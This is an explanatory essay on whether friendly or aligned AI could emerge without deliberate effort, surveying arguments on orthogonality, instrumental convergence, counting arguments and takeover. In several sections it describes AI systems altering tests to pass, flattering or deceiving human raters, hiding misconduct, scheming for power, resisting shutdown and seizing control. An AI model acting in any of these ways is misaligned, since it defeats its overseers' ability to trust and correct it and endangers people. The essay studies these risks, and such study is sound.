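# Whether friendly AI can arrive without deliberate effort, and what that means for risk analyses

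## What friendly AI means, and what counts as no deliberate effort

Friendly AI is highly capable artificial intelligence whose actions are good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out the idea at length, and most people who pursue it today call it "AI alignment". Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI assumes that AI will have good values only if somebody works to give it them, and that things will go badly otherwise. Other authors think AI could acquire good values without such work, through luck or because something in the way people build AI makes them more likely. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they differ in what they mean by "friendly" and, even more, by "without such work".

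### From "friendly" to "aligned"

Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He defined friendliness by conduct: the term covers actions that benefit people and do not harm them, on the part of AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It implies no particular inner design. He even allowed that a machine which always took the first option in alphabetical order would be an "entirely acceptable decision system", provided that the results were friendly and stayed so while the machine modified itself. (He did not expect this to work. As far as anyone knows, he added, a mind acts coherently only if it models the world and the results of its actions.)

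He answered the objection that morality is relative by saying that a target exists as long as 95% of people agree that an AI wiping out the human species would be bad. For the finer detail, he took individual choice as his working model, under which a friendly AI causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration and tries to fulfil people's requests.

The glossary of the same work gives "Friendly AI" three senses: a field of study, an AI that its makers designed to be friendly, and an AI that is currently friendly. Friendly AI in the second sense cannot arrive without deliberate effort, because the definition requires that someone designed it to be friendly. Whether it could do so in the third sense is an open empirical question.

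MIRI changed the name in late 2014 because it wanted a more neutral word than "friendliness", which suggested that the whole problem lay in instilling good values. According to the LessWrong discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's drafts of a research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda on 23 December. That agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. It is unclear who thought of the word. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested it to MIRI, but another asked Russell at a public event and reported that he denied coining it.

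The wider field took several years to adopt the term "alignment". A LessWrong post, *Resolved: who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, dates the term's real spread to 2018, when the researcher Rohin Shah used it for his newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, included it in its name.

### Doing what developers intend, and doing good

The new word soon acquired a narrower meaning. By July 2016, MIRI was using "aligned" in a later agenda as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". Paul Christiano (2018) made the narrow sense explicit in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where he wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers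 oranges, Christiano still counts the AI as aligned. He treats working out which action is right as a separate problem, which an aligned AI would attempt and might get wrong.

An AI can therefore be aligned in this sense without being friendly, in two ways. First, the operator may want something bad. For example, a security ministry could train a system that willingly and competently finds dissidents. Second, the operator may mean well but the AI may make mistakes. Christiano lists misunderstood instructions and unforeseen side effects, and he notes that an aligned assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

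An AI can also be good for humanity while disagreeing with its developers about what to do in a particular case. Yudkowsky took Martin Luther King as his model and wanted an AI with its own moral judgement, not one that takes orders from its programmers. He wrote that a "truly perfect" friendly AI would take the friendly action even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that action was.

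Here, "alignment" means how closely what an AI pursues matches what its developers or humanity want. The distinction between developers and humanity matters most when someone argues that alignment will happen by itself. Companies have an obvious reason to sell systems that do what customers ask. That may be enough to show that AIs will be obedient, but we still wouldn't know what people will ask them to do.

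### How developers train a language model

Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a goal system and understand it. Developers now build the leading systems around large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They set the weights by training and don't write the system's values in by hand.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model is given a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and predicts each next word or word fragment from what came before. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a nurse's advice or a fraudster's letter. Developers choose and filter the text, but the training objective at this stage is accurate prediction, not good conduct.

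Post-training turns this all-purpose predictor into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have human raters or other models judge its own answers, and adjust its weights to favour the kind of reply they want. The model learns to follow instructions, keep a consistent manner and refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Most direct work on an AI's conduct happens during post-training, and it mixes commercial and safety aims.

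Developers use reinforcement learning mainly in post-training. The model attempts something, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The weight changes are calculated the same way however the model earned the score, so if it passes the tests by altering them and nobody catches it, training makes that behaviour more likely too. Yudkowsky's design had no such signal. He wrote that friendly AIs would improve themselves by conscious direction, without automatically generated pulses of positive feedback.

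### Arrival by chance and natural arrival

Good values could arise without deliberate effort in two ways. One is chance. Suppose that training could leave a model with any of a great many sets of values, that some of these are good, and that nothing favours the good ones. The chance of friendliness is then the share of possible sets that are good. Few people put much hope in this. Yudkowsky's rule was that a complex evolved trait will not appear in source code by itself. He used it against both the fear that AIs will be selfish of their own accord and the expectation that they will be just like humans.

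Friendly AI can arrive without deliberate effort only if some mechanism pushes AIs towards good values that nobody is aiming for. That mechanism can involve human work, as long as the work has another purpose. For example, customers might abandon rude or dishonest products, and their choices might make AIs considerate as a side effect.

A mechanism that produced one friendly AI should help produce the next, but if the first was friendly by luck, each new system is another chance of failure, so the number of systems matters. For example, if five developers each have an independent 90% chance of building an AI with good values, the probability that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, while the probability that at least three succeed is above 99%. Which figure is relevant depends on how much harm a single bad system can do. In 2001, Yudkowsky considered two assumptions, that a major unfriendly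 act would need a majority of the AIs and that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity. He advised designers to plan for the second.

### Four baselines

Deliberate effort is work that people do in order to make an AI's values good or its conduct safe. Work done to make the AI more capable or easier to sell does not count, even if it happens to improve conduct. The same round of reinforcement learning can therefore be safety work at one company and ordinary product development at another, depending on its purpose. When motives are mixed, a rough test is whether a firm that cared only about sales would have paid for the work anyway.

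The labels researchers give their work are a poor guide to whether they are making a deliberate effort towards friendly AI. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* reports a researcher who claimed to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and its author remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. A small effort still counts as deliberate. Yudkowsky predicted that even an all-out AI project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on everything else as on friendliness, but he still thought the hours spent on friendliness would be decisive.

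When people say what AI will be like "by default", they assume some baseline level of effort, often without stating it. Four baselines are common.

**Nobody aims at good values.** Steve Omohundro argues from this baseline in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), writing that "without special precautions" a goal-driven robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The leading developers all do some safety work now, so this baseline has become largely hypothetical.

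**Developers do only what makes a product usable.** Imagine a firm that sells an AI assistant that answers customers' letters. The firm trains it to be polite, to follow instructions and not to promise refunds that are not available, because clients would otherwise cancel. No one at the firm asks how the assistant would act if it gained control of the company's accounts.

**Developers apply today's methods and never improve them.** This would happen if every developer closed its safety research groups tomorrow but kept running the existing filters, feedback guidelines and tests on each larger model. Forecasting from this baseline means predicting whether present methods will still work on much more capable systems.

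**Present safety teams carry on, but nobody adds to them.** This is the baseline for a donor who wants to know what would happen if she didn't give. The teams keep inventing new methods, so an estimate made on this baseline already includes a good deal of deliberate effort. Shah's much-quoted estimate of roughly 90% is close to this case, because he assumed no additional intervention from people mainly concerned with the long-term future.

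### One set of facts, two answers

An invented case shows how much the baseline can matter. Maria and Tom have studied the subject together and agree about everything, down to the chance of a good outcome at each level of effort:

| Level of effort | Chance of a good outcome (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nobody aims at good values | 10% |
| Developers do only product work | 40% |
| Developers apply today's methods unchanged | 65% |
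| Present safety teams carry on | 90% |
| Present teams carry on, with a large new programme | 93% |

A journalist asks Maria and Tom whether AI is safe by default. Maria takes "by default" to mean that nobody tries to make it safe, and puts the chance at 10%. Tom takes it to mean that the world continues as it is, and puts the chance at 90%. The journalist reports a deep split among experts, although the two answered different questions.

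Both answers are correct, but they inform different decisions. Maria's figure helps to show how much all the existing effort adds, which is 80 percentage points, while Tom's helps to show that the new programme would add three more. Someone raising money for the programme might compare Maria's 10% with the final 93% and claim a gain of 83 points, but 80 of those come from work that is going on anyway. Maria and Tom may also mean different things by "safe". If Tom counts an AI that faithfully serves a dictator as safe and Maria does not, their figures will differ even if they use the same baseline.

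There are four main views on whether friendliness could come unaided:

- It will not. This view leans on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent, which Stuart Armstrong defends in a narrower form in *General Purpose Intelligence*.
- Greater intelligence itself brings moral goodness.
- AI learns human values from the human writing on which developers train it.
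- Ordinary development will correct the faults, because developers and their customers notice problems and have reason to fix them.

The gain from any piece of work is the chance of a good outcome with it minus the chance without it, so the chance at a given baseline of effort limits how much further work can achieve. If the chance is already 90% at today's level of effort, more work can add at most ten percentage points. If it is 10%, more work could add up to ninety, though it might add none. Even ten points may be worth a great deal when the future of humanity is at stake, so a high baseline chance is not by itself a reason to stop. It does affect how many people and how much money should go to this work rather than to something else.

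## The view that friendliness will not come unaided

Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and many writers after them think that an AI able to overpower humanity will probably do great harm unless people first work out how to give it good values. Their case combines four claims. Intelligence does not by itself produce good goals. Agents with very different goals all have reason to seize resources and resist interference. Human values are easy to get slightly wrong, and a slight error can ruin the result. Training rewards a system for what it does, whatever its motive.

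Yudkowsky set out much of this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, which also applies to confident pessimism.

### High intelligence can serve almost any goal

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes AIs as having aims without implying that they have feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue aims at checkmate in the sense that it works out where each move could lead and picks the moves that make checkmate more likely. It doesn't desire checkmate the way a person desires food.

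Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Chess programs make this plausible, because the part that works out what follows from each move is separate from the test that ranks the results. If a programmer reversed the test, the program would be highly skilled at losing. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) reprints a passage in which Bostrom compares AI with a green, scaly alien. Because the alien evolved, it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about loyalty to its group. An AI has no such history and could be stranger.

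People who believe that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them reject the orthogonality thesis. But even if the thesis is true, it only establishes what is possible. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point at Econlib (2016), in reply to a numbered version of Yudkowsky's case. He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, humans included. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that premise plausible, but it doesn't follow from orthogonality.

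### Why different goals lead to the same conduct

Part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Omohundro's self-protecting, resource-hungry robot was an early version. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of making paperclips could both do more with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. In the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined this idea with orthogonality to argue that if the first superintelligent system gains a decisive lead over everyone else, and its goals have nothing to do with human welfare, it has the power and the motive to take what people need to live.

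Karnofsky grants that some aims would give an AI no reason to take over the world. An AI that aims to win a chess championship fairly would defeat its own aim by doing so, and one that aims to sit in a chair for five minutes would have no need to. He doubts that developers will end up with AIs like these, because they will push their systems towards ever more ambitious work. He also describes how modest aims might disappear. Suppose an AI secretly aims to double its computing power. It works well for years because it has to stay in use until it gets the chance. Once it succeeds, it stops trying, and its owners replace it. After many rounds, the AIs still in service are the ones whose aims are hard to satisfy. He calls this a stylised story, and he finds his arguments about power-seeking less convincing than the rest of his case.

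### How a near miss can be a disaster

An AI might have goals close to ours and still produce a terrible future. In the essay "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. In his view, leaving out one value among many removes nearly everything that made the future worth having.

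The argument is strongest for an AI that will decide the whole future according to its own values. Karnofsky sets a much lower standard. By "alignment" he generally means building very powerful systems that don't aim to bring down civilisation, and he would count it a success if they could just work on cures for cancer without endangering everyone. An AI could meet that standard with a very incomplete grasp of human values, provided it left people in charge. So someone who expects AIs to take control can accept most of the case even if they think Yudkowsky is wrong about fragility.

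### Knowing what people want is not caring about it

Pessimists agree that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant, a point people often raise as an objection to their view. If told to make people happy, it would know that they don't want to spend their lives on a drip of pleasure drugs. But pessimists argue that knowledge of what people want is information about the world, and an agent uses information to pursue whatever goals it already has. A swindler may understand an old man's hopes better than his children do and use that understanding to empty the man's bank account.

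Developers can't avoid this problem just by telling the system to adopt good values once it is clever enough to know what they are. They have to give that instruction to an early system that doesn't yet understand it, so they use a stand-in for good values, such as a rule or a score. If the stand-in is slightly wrong, the system may later recognise the mistake but have no reason to correct it, because its reasons come from its existing goals.

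Language models have weakened the part of this argument about timing. After pretraining, a model can already describe in detail what people mean by kindness, so developers don't need to define kindness in code before they start shaping the model's behavior. They still have to get the model to act on the idea instead of only using it to predict what people will say. Whether training on human text partly achieves this by itself is a separate dispute.

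### Training rewards conduct, whatever the motive

In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and most likely a mixture of many such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to quite different conduct in a much cleverer AI that could choose its own surroundings. On this view, we should expect today's chatbots to behave well in conditions like those of their training, and their good behaviour there is little evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

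Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet men aren't eager to donate sperm. In an online poll, they asked people whether they would hypothetically pay $1 to have a million children born next year each carry one of their chromosomes. Since humans have 46 chromosomes, that is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 people refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the sample wasn't representative and that some people may have refused because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

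The analogy shows that a selection process can produce minds with aims other than the one it selects for, but not how often AI training will do so. Karnofsky, who uses the analogy himself, concedes that it has many problems and that developers have tools that natural selection lacked. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, goes further and objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could prove wrong.

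Karnofsky gives a more specific argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Human judges make mistakes, so training can favour an AI that tells them what they want to hear. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers and holds the wrong view on five of the questions. An AI that always tells the truth gets 95 good marks, while one that works out what the judge believes and says that gets 100. The better an AI predicts the judge's beliefs, the more training rewards it. Having a panel check some of the answers helps with the judge's errors, but the AI then earns its marks by convincing the panel. Karnofsky mentions an early case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

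Even a firm that wants an honest assistant, and pays people to reward honest answers, rewards some flattery and deception by accident, so an AI can learn these habits without anyone choosing a bad goal. It is harder to say how far the AI would carry them. Telling human raters what they want to hear is a long way from taking over a country. Karnofsky connects the two by assuming that AI systems learn whatever rule scores best, however complicated, and that developers keep pushing them towards more ambitious tasks.

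### Karnofsky and Cotra: disaster without countermeasures

These assumptions are part of an explicitly conditional claim. Karnofsky argues that disaster is more likely than not if developers build very powerful AI by methods like today's, in a world otherwise like today's, and take no specific measures against the dangers he describes. Ajeya Cotra put the last of these conditions in the title of her 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Karnofsky calls the report the most direct inspiration for his essay, in which he largely tries to present her ideas to a wider audience.

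Karnofsky's "no countermeasures" baseline is close to ordinary product work, in which firms fix the faults that they and their customers notice but make no special effort to find hidden ones. In his story, companies find AIs embezzling money and train them to stop, but they can only punish what they catch. Some AIs become honest, while others become better at hiding. The companies can't easily tell which has happened, and people relax as accidents grow rarer.

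His "more than 50/50" puts the chance of friendly AI arriving unaided below one half at that baseline. He says he is not forecasting what will actually happen, since he ignores how caution might help, and he concedes that he assumes a great deal. Developers who test their models for deception already depart from those assumptions. A reader who takes his figure as the chance of disaster in a world with working safety teams makes the same mistake as the journalist who interviewed Maria and Tom.

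### Byrnes: why superintelligence would be ruthless

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a stronger claim. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lived or died, unless researchers invent techniques that don't yet exist. He thinks applying today's safety methods to each new model would not be enough. He contrasts his view with that of a larger group who put the risk of human extinction between 5% and 50% and who, he says, do not expect ruthlessness by default.

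Byrnes asks how an AI could do something very difficult, such as founding and running an innovative company for years. Random actions would not work, so the AI must have some way of finding the right ones, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people who can already do the task, or it may search for actions that bring about the results it prefers. He calls the second consequentialism. A consequentialist system will use any means that nobody has ruled out. If its aim is for a person to be happy, it may drug them by force, and if it is taught that lying is bad, it may learn instead that getting caught lying is bad. Byrnes says that people who built reinforcement-learning systems in the 2010s know this from experience.

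He accepts that today's language models are not ruthless. He argues that they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and most people aren't ruthless either. But he thinks imitation can never take them far beyond what people have already written. He expects developers either to add the full power of consequentialism to language models or to build superintelligence by some other method that relies on it, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases.

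In one illustration, Byrnes imagines millions of AIs living in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences and industries, as humans did over a similar time, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks the only way is to judge ideas by their results. Over the centuries, what the AIs learned from human writing would matter less and less.

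A commenter on the post pointed out that humans in the box would also make progress by pursuing results, but they have social instincts and needn't become ruthless. An AI that imitates people well enough might pick up that combination. The commenter also thought that Byrnes was relying on older evidence about where language models get their abilities, since developers now use more and more reinforcement learning. Still, the commenter expected that developers would probably make such AIs ruthless by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person who has learned a subject but not the open-ended process of learning it.

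Byrnes says that humans are non-ruthless because evolution specifically favored it, so he accepts that powerful planning and concern for others can go together. His argument therefore depends less on the nature of consequentialism than on whether training future AIs will preserve or reproduce whatever makes people considerate. He gives good reasons to doubt that it will, but they don't justify near-certainty that it won't.

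### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, attacked an earlier version of the case in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

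- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

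Goertzel thought the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the rest. Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. He had no strong sense of what would follow a takeoff by an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven friendly. He also wrote that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

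His point about robustness doesn't fully answer the pessimists' worry. Human values may survive centuries of change among humans, who inherit much the same brains, and still be hard to put into a machine. He was right that the case for needing a proof was weak, but later versions of the argument don't depend on needing one. Karnofsky's version doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff either, because he thinks that AIs no smarter than a capable human could overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

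Goertzel also proposed deliberate effort toward friendliness. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as robot butlers and artificial toddlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide whether to continue. He disagreed with the Singularity Institute mainly about what kind of effort would work and how dangerous it was to experiment first.

### What counting goals can show

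What people now call counting arguments still use the idea of drawing a mind at random. Their premise is that far more possible goals would be bad for humanity than good, and their conclusion is that an AI's goals will probably be bad unless something favours the good ones. That conclusion depends on how one counts the possible goals.

Take an AI that looks after patients at home. Suppose that four goals would each explain its good conduct in training: it aims at the patients' wellbeing, at high ratings, at completed tasks or at staying in service. Only the aim of wellbeing is good. The chance that the AI has it comes out very differently under different assumptions, all of them invented:

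| How the goals are weighted | Chance that the goal is good |
|---|---|
| All four goals equally likely | 25% |
| Ratings split into three goals (patients', relatives' and inspectors' ratings), all six equally likely | 17% |
| "Good" and "bad" equally likely | 50% |
| Simpler goals favoured, with wellbeing a quarter as likely as each of the others | 8% |
| Four equal goals, then training that favours wellbeing nine to one over each of the others | 75% |
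| Four equal goals, then training that favours ratings nine to one over each of the others | 8% |

The top three rows describe the same AI and differ only in how they divide up the possibilities. The bottom two rows show why training matters more than the count of possibilities. Trainers who can tell when a patient is really better off can raise the chance from 25% to 75%, but trainers who reward high ratings by mistake make the odds worse.

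*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in geometry. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is drawn at random between two points on the circle. "At random" doesn't specify how to choose the line, and the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle.

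Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and reject all such reasoning. They mainly target Joe Carlsmith's argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims to gain power later. Carlsmith reasoned that schemers can score well in training with a very wide range of goals, while other AIs need fairly specific ones. He concluded that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce schemers.

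Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are vastly more ways to get those 992 right and nearly all the others wrong than to get most of the others right as well. If counting these ways predicted the outcome of training, the network would have failed on new problems, but networks trained like this do learn to add. A different experiment showed that bad solutions were available close to the network that normal training found, which was 98.5% accurate on new examples. Researchers deliberately produced nearby networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Training is evidently very different from drawing at random from the solutions that fit the training examples.

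This defeats any argument that goes straight from the number of bad goals to a high probability of disaster. It is a weaker objection to the claim that training doesn't settle an AI's motives, because the network's new problems were sums of the same kind as the old ones, with answers that anyone can check. An AI that aims at patients' wellbeing and an AI that aims at ratings might do equally well on thousands of new cases and differ only when there is a chance to falsify the ratings.

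Belrose and Pope deny that an AI has a true goal hidden behind its behaviour. In their view, it has a collection of habits, which people sum up with the word "goal". They give the example of a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through more and more plans, they argue, it would come up with something odd, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start to blackmail the management. They also hold that an AI is aligned in every way that matters in practice if it behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. That is reassuring only if training has covered the situations that matter, and nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to seize power.

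*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers actually train AIs. One commenter who defends counting put the chance that a random superintelligent neural network would be friendly at practically zero. He raised it to about 20% for one built from a pretrained language model, and to perhaps 50% after post-training. He said these were just the first numbers that came into his head, but nearly all of his final figure comes from the details of training. Karnofsky's argument about mistaken judges is also about training, so the objections to counting don't apply to it. It needs evidence about how often judges make such mistakes and what AIs learn from them.

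### Would an AI that cared a little spare humanity?

Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that took control with unintended goals would not leave people alive if it were wholly indifferent to them. It could get energy from living things, and even if it left people's bodies alone, using up the sun for fuel would freeze the Earth. Humans who had built one superintelligence could also build a rival. Horses outlived their economic use because some people like having them around, and Soares agreed that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them. But he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

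Christiano replied that a takeover might well kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on things they barely care about. Even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive could therefore be enough for an AI to spare them. Christiano expected AIs to have messy preferences, as people do, and saw many ways they could come to care a little about the civilisation that made them.

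He thought other causes of death were more likely. AIs at war with one another might need to grab resources quickly, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. An AI might also actively prefer that humans be gone, since a small preference could be for or against human survival.

Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to replace them with an improved copy, which he counted as killing them. He also expected one AI to win quickly, without a long fight over resources. Another participant first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He or she later lowered that estimate to about 20%, with perhaps a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half.

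These figures all assume that the takeover has happened, so they don't measure how likely a takeover is. An AI that spares people is also not necessarily friendly. If it keeps humanity alive on one planet and takes everything else, people permanently lose most of what they might have achieved, which is still an existential catastrophe. Christiano said that the exact chance of mass death made little difference to how much he cared about the risk, partly because he wanted humanity to build a flourishing civilisation and not merely survive.

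## The view that greater intelligence brings moral goodness

Some people expect intelligence alone to make an AI friendly, largely regardless of what its developers wanted. They think a clever enough AI would work out what is right, much as it would work out physics, and would then do it. If a dictator built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) to hunt down dissidents, they would expect it to eventually see that the work was wrong and refuse.

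### The argument in four steps

The argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. Acting on them would be good for humans.

The first premise is moral realism. The second is that a mind can come to know moral truths, which moral sceptics deny. The third draws on motivational internalism, the claim that sincere moral judgement motivates by itself. According to internalists, a woman who sincerely judges that she ought to return a lost wallet must feel some motivation to return it. Externalists think she could make the same judgement and feel none, because the motivation comes from a separate desire to do what is right. Neither realism nor internalism supports the fourth premise.

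The argument works only if all four premises hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would put the chance of friendliness arriving by this route at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But if the argument works, it applies even in the baseline case, where nobody aims at good values.

The philosopher David Chalmers connects the dispute with an older one between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could value anything, while Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then AIs that rapidly became more intelligent would rapidly become more moral too. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and that a brilliant engineer might lack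 it. He also notes that if Kant was right, later AIs might reject the values that people gave to earlier ones, so developers' deliberate efforts could be futile as well as unnecessary.

### Yudkowsky's early confidence

Yudkowsky did much to persuade people that making AI friendly takes deliberate effort, but at first he believed the opposite. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he recalls thinking that a superintelligence could reason about right and wrong and would certainly reach the correct answer. He didn't assume that people would like the answer. It seemed to him less likely that killing people was right, but he wasn't sure.

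Yudkowsky had avoided thinking hard about where the AI would get its method for discovering morality. A program that looks for large prime numbers needs a test for whether a number is prime, and somebody has to supply the test or a way of finding one. He had no such test for what is right. If he couldn't write a procedure for discovering morality into the first AI, he had no reason to expect that AI to write one into its successor.

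Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He had once believed that if humanity survived dangers such as nanotechnology, superintelligence would follow and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". By 2001 he accepted that friendliness had to be considered, but he compares himself then to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because death isn't quite real to him. In 2002 he concluded that he should stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI.

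Much of the essay is about taking risks. Its main lesson is that a clever argument for going ahead gives no protection if the argument is wrong, which is good advice but doesn't show whether intelligence leads to goodness. A better objection is that nobody has written a method for discovering morality into the AI. A moral realist can reply that nobody wrote one into human beings either. If there are moral truths, people seem to have found some of them by ordinary reflection, and perhaps an AI could do the same.

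### Could an AI find moral truths?

Whether greater intelligence brings moral goodness depends on what moral truths are like. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a set of notes on Carlsmith's essays, reports that he takes one version of moral realism especially seriously, in which moral truths lie outside the natural world that science describes but reason can still reach them. Greater intelligence might then bring a mind closer to those truths. Carlsmith is sceptical. One well-known difficulty is that truths outside nature would presumably have no effect on brains or computers, so it is hard to see how either could come to track them.

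People also tend to assume that a superintelligence would discover what they already believe. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggested superintelligent beings might come to hold certain Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers noted that these were the views Shanahan was most sympathetic to, and joked that by the same reasoning superintelligences would certainly be dualists like him. He thought they were more likely to have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated. If he is right, we can't predict how a superintelligence would behave from our own moral opinions.

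Even if greater intelligence eventually leads to moral goodness, a dangerous AI could come first. An AI might need to be far wiser than any human to settle questions that have divided philosophers for centuries, but it could do enormous harm without being nearly so wise. The philosopher Leonard Dung notes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it surpassed people in a few strategically important fields, without being a superintelligence.

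### Why an AI might never revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals. They break the usual case for AI risk into two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both claims are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns intelligence like ours, only much greater. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals already set. Because the two claims use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

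Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence alone could make an AI dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but a chess program has no information about anything outside the board. To become a threat, it would have to step back from the game and notice things such as its electricity supply. When people step back in this way, it changes what they want. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, but never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why it would realise the first but not the second.

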